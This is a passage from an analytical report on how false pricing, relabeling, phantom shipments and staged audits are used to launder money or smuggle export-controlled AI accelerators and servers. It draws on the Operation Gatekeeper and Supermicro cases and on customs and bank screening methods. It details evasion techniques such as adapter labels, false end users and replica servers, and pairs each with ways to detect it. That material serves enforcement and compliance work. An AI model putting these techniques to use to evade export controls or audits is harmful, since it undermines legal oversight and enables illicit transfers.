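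Repeated odd prices are more informative than a single one. In their chapter of the WCO study, Philip Hong and Simon Pak calculate that a trader with 100 sales has about a 1 in 47 million chance of pricing more than half of them above the upper quartile. The calculation assumes that the trader sells the same mix of goods as everyone else. They acknowledge that a dealer in high-end products could constantly exceed the upper quartile for honest reasons. The same applies to a company that sells only the newest AI servers.

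### The original studies and their critics

Pak and Zdanowicz applied the test to all US trade for 2001, across 16,390 import codes, 8,568 export codes and 230 countries, with separate limits for each country. They estimated that over-invoiced imports and under-invoiced exports had shifted $156.2 billion of income out of the United States, which lost the government $53.1 billion at a tax rate of 34%. Their examples included plastic buckets from the Czech Republic at $972.98 each and missile and rocket launchers exported to Israel at $52.03 each. In *Assessing the Potential Impact of Abnormal Pricing Violations on State Corporate Tax*, Christian and Zdanowicz (2016) applied the same range to every US import and export from 2005 to 2009 to estimate how much corporate tax individual states had lost.

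Prices like these are a good reason to ask for the documents. The totals are much less convincing because they count every price outside the limits as false. Nitsch objects that the limits are arbitrary, so narrowing them automatically increases the amount of misinvoicing found. The test also checks only the price per item, so it can miss a declaration that misstates both the value and the quantity.

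Estimates of false pricing can depend heavily on which trades are used for comparison. Hong and Pak describe a study of capital flight from Russia to the United States between 1995 and 1999. The researchers estimated $1.86 billion when they compared prices only with other US–Russian trade, and $8.92 billion when they compared them with US trade with all countries.

A study of European imports from the Democratic Republic of Congo estimated undervaluation at €9.95 billion based on world prices, more than the €8.06 billion that importers had declared in total. The estimate almost disappeared when the goods were compared with other Congolese goods instead. Congolese diamonds and cobalt ore may have been of poor quality, or most traders may have declared them too low, which would have lowered the price limits used to detect undervaluation.

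Comparing declared prices with outside prices can expose false pricing that is common to most of the market. The interquartile test cannot detect it, because the test bases its normal range on the declared prices themselves. Hong and Pak, with a colleague, studied US banana imports from Latin America and the Caribbean from 2000 to 2009, and the interquartile test found little mispricing. A comparison with the free-market price of bananas, however, showed undervaluation equal to 54% of the declared import value.

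Simple errors can also greatly inflate the totals. One US export record for 2016 showed a million gas turbine engines going to France for $1 each. The test counted $182 billion of underpricing for that record, half of the total underpricing it found in US exports that year. Hong and Pak treat the record as a probable data error and recommend that customs check the documents behind every suspicious price.

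### What happens when customs acts on the results

A price test can still be useful to customs if it finds false declarations more often than existing methods do. Choi's *Identifying trade mis-invoicing through customs data analysis* tested this on about two million import declarations that one unnamed country received in 2016. Choi sorted them into 9,086 product groups, applied the quartile limits and kept only the flagged imports whose product and partner country also showed a gap in a mirror comparison. Customs had penalised 18% of the roughly 35,000 imports that both tests marked as undervalued, compared with 4.5% of all imports and 12% of those that officers had chosen to inspect. Among inspected imports that both tests also marked as undervalued, customs had penalised 36%.

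The results for overvalued imports were very different. The tests marked about 92,000 of them, but customs had penalised only 1%. Choi suggests that the customs service had not properly assessed this risk at the border, which seems likely given what customs officers usually look for. There is therefore reasonable evidence that the method finds importers who declare too little, but almost none on whether it finds launderers who inflate import prices to send money abroad.

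Researchers would ideally train software on confirmed cases, but there are few of them. *Robust inference under Benford's law* (Barabesi, Cerioli and colleagues, 2025) explains that authorities investigate only a small minority of transactions, so many of the supposedly honest ones may be fraudulent. Court judgments can also arrive so late that traders have already changed their methods. Analysts therefore search for outliers.

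Barabesi and colleagues examine the digits in all of a trader's declared values. Under Benford's law, which many large collections of numbers follow, about 30% of values begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. People who invent numbers often miss this pattern, and the new tests are designed to catch those who imitate it in the first digit. The method works only for traders who deal in many different goods. As a rule of thumb, a trader with 500 transactions should deal in at least 100. A broker who sells three models of server has too few, and applying the tests anyway could easily lead to a false accusation.

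Two recent studies show that a price outlier alone does not prove money laundering. *Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports in Global Trade Data* (Bin Ramli, 2025) applied an interquartile test to the price per kilogram in 100,000 United Nations trade records and found 1,351 outliers. After very light shipments were removed, 1,288 remained for customs review. *Pattern Recognition of Aluminium Arbitrage in Global Trade Data* (Bin Ramli, 2025) combined four kinds of analysis across 31 aluminium-related codes and interpreted prices above $160 per kilogram as a sign of trade-based money laundering.

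The United Nations figures combine many shipments of a product between two countries, so an officer could not trace an outlier to one invoice without other records. Some expensive aluminium may also be legitimately expensive, since the codes cover everything from ore to finished household articles. Unlike Choi, neither study confirms its outliers against penalties, so the numbers indicate how much work a customs service would have but not how much fraud it would find.

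European customs services use a related tool, the "fair price" estimates that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) calculates from trade data after removing price outliers. Officers can consult these estimates when goods arrive or in later checks. *Study on fair import prices in the EU* (2024), from the Greek economic research centre KEPE, calls them scientifically weak, partly because they can make an ordinary bulk discount look like undervaluation. This objection applies to an order for 50 servers, since the buyer would expect to pay less per server than someone who buys one.

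### Testing the method on AI hardware

Processors were among the product groups with the most apparent mispricing in Hong and Pak's US figures for 2016. Apparent overpricing equaled 29% of the value of imported processors, and apparent underpricing equaled 83% of the value of exported ones. Fraud on that scale is hard to believe. The product code covers everything from tiny controllers to large processors, and the average exported item was worth about $3.50. A data-center accelerator imported as a bare chip under a code this broad would look greatly overpriced even if its price were correct.

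The same problem arises with servers. Suppose there are 100 records under US code 8471.50.0150, which covers both small motherboards and complete AI racks. Forty are for motherboards at $500, thirty for ordinary processing units at $5,000, twenty for AI servers at $300,000 and ten for racks at $5 million. The middle half of these prices runs from $500 to $300,000. The under-invoiced servers, at $60,000, would pass the test. The test would flag the over-invoiced ones, at $450,000, but also all ten honestly priced racks and any server honestly priced at $310,000.

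A narrower reference group would help. Nastav (2021), in *Tax and Commercial Illicit Financial Flows*, a United Nations training presentation, recommends setting the limits at the lowest level of classification. The ten-digit code is already the lowest level here, so the analyst would need the model name and configuration from the invoice to narrow the group further.

Software cannot easily supply that missing detail. Choi tried dividing each customs code into three clusters by unit price, price per weight and distance from the exporting country. Of the imports flagged as undervalued, the share that customs had penalised fell from 18% to 16%. One likely reason is that price helped define the clusters, so an expensive item with a false low price could be grouped with items that really were cheap.

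AI servers have no benchmark price, even when the exact model is known. Gold does, so Hong and Pak could compare 5,917 export transactions with limits set 10% above and below the monthly London price. *Abnormal pricing commodity trade*, a study of Swiss imports, similarly used market benchmarks for gold, copper, coffee and cocoa. For a B300, limits set 10% above and below the midpoint of the two published US prices would exclude both prices.

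Comparing an invoice with prices from the wrong period adds another error. Hong and Pak warn against using annual price limits for crude oil in 2014, when the monthly price ranged from $56 to $110 a barrel. An analyst who judged December's B300 sales in China by April's quotes would accept an invoice at about a third of the December price and flag an accurate one.

A sudden change in unit value does not prove fraud either. American Action Forum's *Tariff Fraud or Data Flawed* describes a fall in the average declared value of gas ranges imported into the United States from Thailand, from $374 in the first five months of 2025 to $175 in July. New tariffs gave importers a reason to declare less, but a change in the mix of models or a recording error could also lower an average. One large shipment of older machines could likewise lower the average value of imported AI servers.

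For a single purchase, the price history of the machines being sold is a better check than any customs average. A bank could ask the reseller for its own purchase invoice and match the serial numbers to the servers in the new sale. If the reseller paid $300,000 each last month and now bills $60,000, the bank can see the discrepancy without knowing the world price of a server. The check works only if the earlier invoice is genuine, which the manufacturer could confirm.

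### What a false price hides in each kind of hardware

A false price is easiest to defend for used or modified hardware and hardest to defend for a new rack-scale system. The table covers cases where the rest of the paperwork is accurate, including the product, quantity and customer on the invoice.

| Hardware | What a false price can hide | What remains visible |
|---|---|---|
| Loose accelerators and boards | A large transfer of value in a small consignment, because customs codes mix them with much cheaper parts | The model name, the maker's price for it and any second payment |
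| New servers | A moderate overcharge or discount, which the parties can attribute to configuration, scarcity or order size | Serial numbers, the reseller's purchase invoice and a large loss or margin in its accounts |
| Used or modified servers | Almost any price, because condition and repairs affect the value | The accelerator model, the machine's age and what the seller last paid for it |
| Rack-scale systems | Little, because few companies make or buy them and a false price would involve millions of dollars per rack | The maker's contract, the installation work and the buyer's financing |
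| Network switches | An overcharge on the switches that offsets a discount on servers in the same order | The total for the whole order and the separate price of each model |

In every row, anyone trying to stop a covert purchase can still see what the goods are and where they are going. A low price may keep an order below the value at which a bank or customs officer looks closely, but it does not make a restricted accelerator legal to export or change the buyer's name.

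An accurate price may even be more revealing than a false one. If a reseller bought a B300 server for $550,000 and billed a customer $1.5 million, a test for over-invoicing would flag the sale, although nothing on the invoice was false. The bank should then ask why the customer could not buy the server at the ordinary price.

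## False descriptions: relabeled and misclassified hardware

A launderer who misdescribes goods usually labels cheap goods as expensive ones. Suppose a seller ships ten crates of ordinary power adapters worth $20,000 in total but invoices them as ten H200 baseboards, circuit boards that each join eight of Nvidia's H200 accelerators. The false description gives the buyer an apparent reason to wire about $1.85 million. The seller keeps nearly all of it, and neither party cares what happens to the adapters.

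A covert buyer does the reverse, shipping ten real baseboards and describing them as adapters. This is meant to get them past an export control that covers accelerators but not adapters.

US export controls depend on a product's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which is separate from its HS code and reflects what the product can do. The United States introduced controls on advanced accelerators in October 2022 and revised them a year later. The revised rules restricted chips with a total processing performance (a measure of how much arithmetic a chip can do) of 4,800 or more, as well as chips scoring at least 1,600 if their performance was high for their size. The exporter normally works out the ECCN and enters it on the export declaration, usually without anyone checking it first.

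A launderer has reason to avoid falsely describing goods as restricted accelerators, because officials may ask to see a licence. An officer looking for laundering should therefore give more attention to goods declared as expensive equipment that needs no licence, such as many network switches.

### What a false description has to match

A false product name on one document can easily conflict with other records. Suppose each of the covert buyer's ten baseboards costs $185,000 and weighs 40 kilograms when packed. The price is close to what a Texas businessman agreed to pay in the case described below, and the weight is an assumption.

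| | Accurate declaration | Called adapters, true value | Called adapters, low value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared value | $1.85 million | $1.85 million | $20,000 |
| Weight | 400 kg | 400 kg | 400 kg |
| Value per kilogram | $4,625 | $4,625 | $50 |
| What conflicts with the declaration | Nothing, but the boards may need a licence | The price, which is far too high for adapters | The seller's invoice and the payment, both for $1.85 million |

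Insurance creates the same difficulty. A $20,000 policy would cover almost none of the owner's loss if the crates disappeared, while a $1.85 million policy would put the true value in an insurer's files.

The HS code also has to match the false description. An exporter who calls an accelerator board a "computer part" may not need to change the code, because the codes for computer parts already cover cheap goods. An exporter who calls it an electrical switch needs a code from a different tariff chapter.

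Packaging and the seller's records are harder to make consistent with a false description. The manufacturer's boxes carry its name, model numbers and serial numbers, and a careful seller records which serial numbers went to which customer. An exporter can relabel the boxes but cannot change the sales records of a company that has no part in the scheme.

### Operation Gatekeeper

Alan Hao Hsu of Missouri City, Texas, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025, to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 accelerators between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them.

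Prosecutors charged two other men, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong. In sworn statements, two special agents of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, set out the allegations against Yuan (Fox, 2025, *Criminal Complaint*) and Gong (O'Neill, 2025, *Criminal Complaint*).

The $160 million figure includes attempts. The Wire China, a business news magazine, citing Hsu's plea agreement, reports that he agreed to buy more than 7,000 accelerators from the computer maker Lenovo for about that amount. Fox puts the actual purchases by Hsu's company at $60 million or more.

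The first purchase, in October 2024, was of 60 H100 baseboards for $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the end user was in the United States, although the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A logistics company collected the boards in North Carolina, took them to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong. Lenovo says Hsu deceived it, and The Wire China found no indication in the court documents that Lenovo took part in the scheme.

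Hsu then ordered 300 more baseboards for $55.6 million, using a deposit from Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company. This time he named an AI company in Thailand as the end user. BIS agents detained the first 32 boards in Atlanta in February 2025. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news outlet, reports that the shipping information was misclassified.

After Atlanta, Hsu sent goods through warehouses around New York, where other people allegedly relabeled them. According to O'Neill, Gong, who owned a technology company in Brooklyn, hired workers known as "engineers" and directed them through a group chat whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses". They covered Nvidia's name and barcodes with labels for SANDKYAN, a brand that agents could not find. One worker told agents that he had relabeled boxes for Gong four or five times.

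From March 12 to at least May 13, 2025, a New York shipping company filed export declarations for goods it called "adapter group", "adapter module" and "adapter board". It stated that the goods needed no licence, left the ECCN field blank and gave an air freight facility near Toronto's airport as the final destination. It named a Colorado company as the exporter. When agents went to the Colorado company's address, they found a co-working space where nobody had heard of it.

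A bill of lading from the same month named a Hong Kong company as the final recipient of three pallets of "adapter groups", and the invoice listed 23 pieces under the SANDKYAN name. Agents believe these were accelerators, but they inferred this from the matching false description, which is weaker evidence than a physical inspection.

The scheme failed because people outside it saw the hardware. On May 10, 2025, agents received information about pallets of Nvidia products at a warehouse in New Jersey. A representative of the logistics company leasing the warehouse told the agents that orders for these goods typically gave only the number, weight and dimensions of the pallets, without the usual description of their contents. The representative had watched the engineers at work and photographed an open box of Nvidia products.

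An undercover agent visited on May 12 and saw two workers replacing the labels. One said the change was for "export purposes" and did not want to discuss it further. By the next day the outer boxes carried "Adapter Group" labels, and someone had put new tape over the anti-tampering tape. The new labels listed Taiwan as the origin, although a message in the group chat five days earlier had described new adapter labels marked as made in China.

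Agents removed the goods, and the people expecting them concluded that the undercover agent had stolen them. Fox alleges that one of these people offered $1 million for the return of the goods, which would be hard to explain if the shipment had contained only adapters. Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, allegedly helped organize six people to inspect the goods before the payment. They arrived on May 27 with an inventory that listed 91 H200 baseboards under their real name, and with photographs of boards bearing the SANDKYAN labels. The buyers needed an accurate inventory to know what they were paying for, and undercover agents watched the inspectors use it.

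The next day BIS formally detained baseboards and servers worth about $30.3 million. Agents still could not identify the model of 23 baseboards because of the altered labels.

Members of the group then allegedly discussed how to explain the hardware to BIS. One document listed contracts, purchase orders and invoices that they still had to fill in. In a voice message that Fox quotes, Yuan warned that the timing was wrong on some of the papers and that manipulating them would be obvious.

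The description of a smaller consignment changed while agents were following it. In late May an employee of Yuan's company told the agents that boxes of Nvidia accelerators were in its Virginia office. The agents traced the boxes to a New Jersey warehouse that handled only imports. Labels there described the contents as "contactor controllers", which are parts for heavy-duty electrical switches, and the packing slip named a German customer.

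After the agents' visit, the destination changed to Taiwan. The new invoice and packing list described 85 "PCIE Modules", which connect components inside a computer, but the shipment's commodity description still referred to contactor controllers. On June 10 agents opened all 26 boxes and found 85 Nvidia A100 accelerators worth about $663,000. The packing list gave the correct number of items and boxes, so counting them would not have revealed the false description.

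Hsu has agreed to cooperate with the authorities and could receive a shorter sentence, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. The court set his sentencing for February 18, 2026, but neither The Wire China's coverage in March nor Bloomberg's in June mentions a sentence for him or Hao Global.

Gong is charged with conspiring to smuggle goods, and Yuan with conspiring to violate export control law. Both have pleaded not guilty. Their trial was due to begin on June 15, 2026, but Judge Kenneth Hoyt postponed it without setting a new date, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026).

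A change in policy caused part of the delay. On the day the Justice Department announced the charges, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to vetted customers in China. Prosecutors maintain that nobody had a licence for the exports in 2025. Judge Hoyt had ordered prosecutors to give the defense nonpublic White House records on the subject, but he dropped that demand, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

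### Cases in California and Taiwan

A covert buyer who gives a false destination may not need to misdescribe the hardware. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* summarizes a Los Angeles case in which shipments left the United States labeled for Malaysia or Singapore. The paperwork appeared valid, and prosecutors said that neither destination required a licence at the time. An officer who opened a crate and found the accelerators listed on the invoice would have had no obvious reason to stop it. Only a check on the recipient, or on where the goods went next, could have exposed the diversion.

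On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences unless the buyer had its headquarters in the United States. An accurate description will now prompt a licence check on many shipments to these countries, so covert buyers have a stronger reason to falsify the description.

On October 1, 2026, agents arrested the owner of a technology company in the San Gabriel Valley, near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) announced a three-count indictment for allegedly smuggling servers to China. The alleged amount, more than $300 million, is nearly twice the total in Operation Gatekeeper.

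Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people on August 24, 2026, and allege that 74 of 130 B300 servers reached China. At the October ex-factory price of about $550,000 each, those 74 would have cost about $41 million. The false statements at the center of the case concern who would use the servers and where.

The makers knew the goods were B300 servers, so the check that allegedly failed was Nvidia's review of its customers, because insiders helped the buyers pass it. EconoTimes gives no details of the customs declarations, so the case is poor evidence on whether a false product name can get a server out of Taiwan.

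### How well the checks work

In a classification review, the reviewer checks the HS code and the ECCN against the product, which works well when the reviewer has a model number. Fox gives the ECCN for each item in the Gatekeeper case: H100 and H200 accelerators and their baseboards fall under 4A090.a, a loose A100 accelerator under 3A090.a, and certain Supermicro servers with A100 baseboards under 5A002.z. An official who reads "H200" on an invoice can look up the model and see that a shipment to China needs a licence.

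A description like "adapter module" gives the reviewer nothing to look up. The reviewer has to ask the exporter for technical details, and the exporter may lie again. When BIS asked about the 85 accelerators, one of the alleged conspirators said he had given the freight forwarder a "PCIE Module Catalogue". A blank ECCN field is also a reason to ask for details, and Fox calls leaving it blank a known tactic. But a blank field is probably weak evidence alone, because many ordinary goods have no specific ECCN.

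Weight-to-value ratios are most useful when an exporter changes the description of the goods but not the price. Adapters at $4,625 per kilogram should stand out even to an officer who knows nothing about AI. The ratio is much less useful if the exporter also declares a low value, because $50 per kilogram is believable for adapters. Neither complaint gives the declared values of the SANDKYAN shipments, so it is unclear whether this test would have caught them.

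Software that screens declarations for controlled goods can search for names such as "Nvidia" or "H200". Relabeling defeats that search, but the exporter's filings may still show a suspicious pattern. For two months, the New York shipping company filed similar vague descriptions on behalf of a company with no known business, for delivery to a freight facility, where computers would not be installed. Customs already had these records, and agents searched them in May, after learning of the warehouse. A search for the same combination in March might have led them there sooner. It would also have flagged some honest exporters of ordinary electrical parts, so customs would need enough staff to follow up.

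An X-ray image shows shapes and densities, so it could probably reveal that a crate declared as small adapters holds large baseboards, each with eight accelerators under heavy metal heat sinks. It is much less likely to distinguish an AI server from an ordinary server with a similar case, and it cannot show whether an accelerator is an older model or a restricted new one.

Opening the box gives the best evidence, and it settled the matter for the 85 accelerators in a single day. But the officer has to know what the hardware should look like, and the 23 unidentified baseboards show that someone holding the goods can still be unsure of the model. An officer who is unsure could send photographs and serial numbers to the maker, or have a technician run the board in a compatible machine and read its identity from the software.

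Serial-number stickers are not conclusive either. EconoTimes reports that the indictment in a separate case involving Supermicro servers alleges that a broker and others swapped stickers the night before a US government inspection. It also alleges the use of dummy servers.

Customs services cannot open every box of computer parts, so the usefulness of inspections depends on which boxes they choose. Information about the warehouse prompted the inspection in New Jersey, and an employee prompted the one in Virginia. Warehouse workers and freight forwarders handle the boxes before customs does, and they can notice when an order doesn't list the contents or when strangers arrive with sheets of new labels. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that rewards for whistleblowers could bring in more such reports.

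### Why a bank can rarely judge a vague description

"PCIE modules" is a common description of ordinary goods. A bank employee who reads it on an invoice cannot inspect the shipment and usually has no ECCN to check, and the HS codes for computer parts are so broad that they would not help much.

A letter of credit adds little protection, since the bank checks only the documents. The bank would notice a conflict only if one document used a different name, as happened with the 85 accelerators.

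The bank that handles the purchase may also never see the false description. Hsu bought accelerators from Lenovo under their real name but lied about the end user. The adapter labels were added later, when the goods were already in a warehouse and may already have been paid for. Lenovo's invoice would have shown a bank an accurate product name and a believable price, so the wire transfers from abroad that funded the purchase were a better clue.

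Asking for an invoice does not solve the problem, because people can fabricate one on request. When the alleged conspirators arranged the $1 million payment for the goods they believed were stolen, one of them asked the undercover agent for a fictitious invoice that the paying company could use to justify the payment.

A bank can still calculate the unit price by dividing the invoice total by the quantity. If an invoice lists ten "adapters" at $185,000 each, the bank should ask for the maker's name, the model number and the export control classification number (ECCN). A customer with a real order can easily supply these, and the bank can then check them with the maker.

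### Which hardware a false name can hide

Loose accelerators and baseboards are the easiest to disguise. They are small enough to mix with other parts, they fall under broad customs codes, and a new label can hide the model even from an investigator. Someone with the right knowledge would probably notice a false name after opening the box, but vague paperwork gives that person little reason to choose that box for inspection.

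New AI servers are harder to pass off as something else, though an exporter can truthfully call one a "computer server" without disclosing that it is built for AI. Customs should require the full model and configuration and check the serial number against the maker's records. Used and modified servers are harder to verify because their parts may no longer match those records and a low declared value is more plausible.

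A complete rack-scale system is hard to disguise with a false description. It weighs far too much to be a box of adapters, few companies make one, and an inspector would easily notice its liquid cooling and dense cabling. But if the exporter ships its trays separately, customs faces much the same problem as with servers and boards.

Covert buyers have less reason to misdescribe network switches, since many switches need no licence. It is more useful to them to declare a server as a switch, because the metal case and the price are both believable and an officer may have to look inside to tell the difference. A launderer can declare a cheap switch as an expensive one, which an officer can again check by the model number.

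## Phantom shipments, repeated invoices and stand-in goods

An invoice can give the right price and product name for goods that were never shipped. The table shows how the remaining techniques on FATF's list would work in a sale of twenty servers, at an invented price of $300,000 each, by a reseller that colludes with its customer. The customer pays every invoice in full.

| Technique | What the seller bills | What travels | Who gains |
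|---|---|---|---|
| Under-shipment | 20 servers, $6 million | 12 servers | Seller, by $2.4 million |
| Over-shipment | 20 servers, $6 million | 28 servers | Buyer, by $2.4 million |
| Phantom shipment | 20 servers, $6 million | Nothing | Seller, by $6 million |
| Multiple invoicing | The same 20 servers three times, $18 million | 20 servers | Seller, by $12 million |

A phantom shipment sold on open account may need only an invoice. Under a letter of credit, the bank also expects a transport document, so someone has to forge an air waybill or find a forwarder willing to issue a false one. Some countries with currency controls require proof of import before money can leave, so the importer has to file a customs declaration for goods that do not exist.

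In multiple invoicing, the parties use one genuine set of shipping documents to support several invoices, which they often take to different banks. Honest buyers also make several payments for one order. A data-center company might pay a 30% deposit of $1.8 million, the remaining $4.2 million on delivery and a support fee later. Only a bank that handles all the payments citing an order can add them up and ask about any total above the contract price.

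Under-shipment and over-shipment are fairly easy to check because airlines weigh cargo to load aircraft safely. If each server weighs 150 kilograms, as assumed earlier, the airline should record 3,000 kilograms for twenty servers, 1,800 for twelve and 4,200 for twenty-eight. However, weighing cannot distinguish servers from scrap of the same weight.

Only over-shipment, of the four methods, could give a covert buyer unrecorded hardware, because the eight extra servers appear on no invoice or export declaration. The seller would still want $2.4 million for them, and the maker would still know which customer it had sold them to.

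### What a covert buyer could do with a phantom shipment

A covert buyer might pay for a phantom shipment to fund a company that buys hardware elsewhere. Suppose the buyer wants a small reseller abroad to purchase accelerators on its behalf. The reseller's bank would probably ask about $6 million from an unknown investor, but it might accept the same sum as sales income if it arrived as payment for twenty servers. The reseller could then place a real order in its own name.

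Phantom shipments are easiest to detect by checking the reseller's stock. A company that sold twenty servers must have bought or built them, so it should have a supplier's invoice and twenty serial numbers. A reseller that reports large sales before it has made any purchases deserves a closer look.

A company can also use a phantom shipment to hide how it spent money. If it spends $6 million on something else but records servers of that value as assets, its accounts will still balance, and the false entry can go unnoticed until an auditor asks to see the machines.

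Both uses are possibilities rather than documented practice with AI hardware. In the Gatekeeper and Keelung cases, the goods were real.

### Borrowing against the same servers twice

Lenders have a more direct reason to worry about invented sales. A company that has sold goods on credit can borrow against the unpaid invoice, and the lender might advance 80% of its value, or $4.8 million on the $6 million sale. If the company takes the same invoice to three lenders, it collects $14.4 million against a single $6 million debt.

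Companies can achieve much the same with circular sales. One company sells twenty servers to a second, which sells them to a third, which sells them back to the first. Each sale produces an invoice that a lender may finance, whether or not the servers exist. New loans can repay the old ones for a while, so the borrowers look reliable.

Lenders know this kind of fraud mainly from commodity trading. In 2024 a Singapore court convicted the founder of Hin Leong, an oil trading company, of cheating the bank HSBC with documents for oil sales that had not taken place. The US charges in the main AI server cases concern smuggling and export controls, not loans.

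Circular sales of AI servers would be hard to spot, because several brokers might legitimately resell the same scarce server within a month at rising prices. A lender should therefore record serial numbers and ask why any server has returned to a company that already sold it.

### The Supermicro servers case

In the reverse of a phantom shipment, real machines leave while documents or imitations make it look as if they stayed. US prosecutors allege this in *United States v. Liaw*, the largest of the AI server cases described here.

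In March 2026, U.S. prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the server maker Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The indictment does not name the company, but Supermicro confirmed the connection in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) and noted that it was not a defendant.

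The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang directed executives at a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", to order servers as though for its own use. Many of the servers allegedly went from the United States to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1. A logistics firm allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes, and they continued to China without an export licence.

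Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to the US Department of Justice. Prosecutors say that servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, but the department gives no total for what reached China. Some news reports treat the $2.5 billion in purchases as the amount diverted.

Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's purchases grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it appear Company-1 had enough data-center space for everything it was buying.

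The defendants allegedly staged thousands of non-working replica servers for auditors to see in the places where Company-1 was supposed to be storing the real ones. Supermicro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025, EconoTimes reports, but prosecutors say the real machines had already gone to China. One auditor was elsewhere, "enjoying entertainment paid for" by Company-1, while Sun supplied photos and videos of the replicas, according to the California television station KION.

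Even if the count of 2,107 servers had been honest, they would have been worth about $632 million at the hypothetical price of $300,000 each, roughly a quarter of what Company-1 bought over the two years. The rest could have been at other sites, but an auditor would have needed to see those sites too.

Some of the same dummies were used again in December 2025, when the US Commerce Department came to inspect the servers. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing for the visit. They allegedly loosened labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moved them onto the dummies and their boxes. EconoTimes dates the recording to December 18, the day before the inspection, and adds that Sun allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

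### Pleas and the latest charges

*Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026) cites the court docket as showing that Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement November 12, but other reports from early October support the docket's date. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) lists the four counts he admitted: conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice.

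Sun must give prosecutors information and testimony if they ask, and his sentencing is set for September 8, 2027. His plea is strong evidence that a diversion scheme existed, but it does not establish what Liaw or Chang knew.

Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on May 3, 2027. Chang has not appeared in court. Supermicro said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026).

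A superseding indictment, which replaces the earlier one, became public on December 8, 2026. It adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen who remains a fugitive, as a defendant and alleges that he ordered servers for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and for customers in China, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Scribner (2026), in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*, reported that Shao allegedly financed purchases for Megaspeed and used his own companies to hide whom the orders were for.

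Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) describes how one order allegedly got around a compliance check. Supermicro put a hold on Megaspeed around late February 2025. Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass Supermicro's checks, and Liaw allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company instead. Liaw allegedly wrote in a text message that Megaspeed was the real buyer.

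Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025. The indictment charges three individuals. Megaspeed has previously described its business as legitimate and lawful and said it was conducting an internal inquiry. In early December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers that Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, and promised to look further.

### What the banks could have seen

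Payments for Company-1's servers passed through financial institutions in New York, according to the indictment. A bank checking these payments for phantom shipments would have found little wrong, because a well-known manufacturer had sold real servers and delivered them to the customer named on the invoice.

A bank would have done better to ask about the buyer's income. A company that rents out computing power needs customers, electricity and a building, and it earns nothing from servers stored in a warehouse. The bank could have asked for rental contracts and power bills to see how Company-1 expected to recover $2.5 billion. The false leases were allegedly made to answer a similar question from Supermicro, so the bank would also have had to contact the landlord.

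A lender that had accepted the servers as security for a loan would have had even more at stake. If Company-1 had stopped paying, the lender could have ended up with a warehouse full of replicas.

The dummies should have left records, because someone had to make thousands of them and deliver them to the warehouse. There may be supplier invoices or customs entries for large numbers of cheap server cases. A customs service that saw such imports going to a company known for buying expensive servers would have had good reason to ask what they were for.

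### Checking the bill of lading and tracking the cargo

A bank does not need to see the goods to check whether a shipment took place. For sea cargo, it can ask the shipping line or a verification service whether the bill of lading is genuine. It can also look up the container number in the line's tracking records. Ships broadcast their positions, so the bank can see whether the named vessel was in port on the loading date.

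These checks are good at detecting invented voyages but provide much weaker evidence of what a sealed container holds, because the shipping line usually relies on the shipper's description. Crews can also switch off a ship's transmitter or broadcast a false position, although a container line with a published timetable has little reason to do either.

Most AI servers travel by air, so the air waybill matters more than the bill of lading used for sea freight. A bank can normally use the air waybill number to find the airline's record of the flight, the number of pieces and the weight. Forwarders often combine several customers' goods under one airline waybill and give each customer a separate "house" waybill. The airline may have no record of a house waybill, so a bank should also ask for the airline waybill number.

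A record of one shipment can also expose multiple invoicing. If three invoices cite the same waybill number, or three different numbers of which only one exists, the bank can stop the extra payments. In open-account trade, the bank usually has to ask for the waybill number first.

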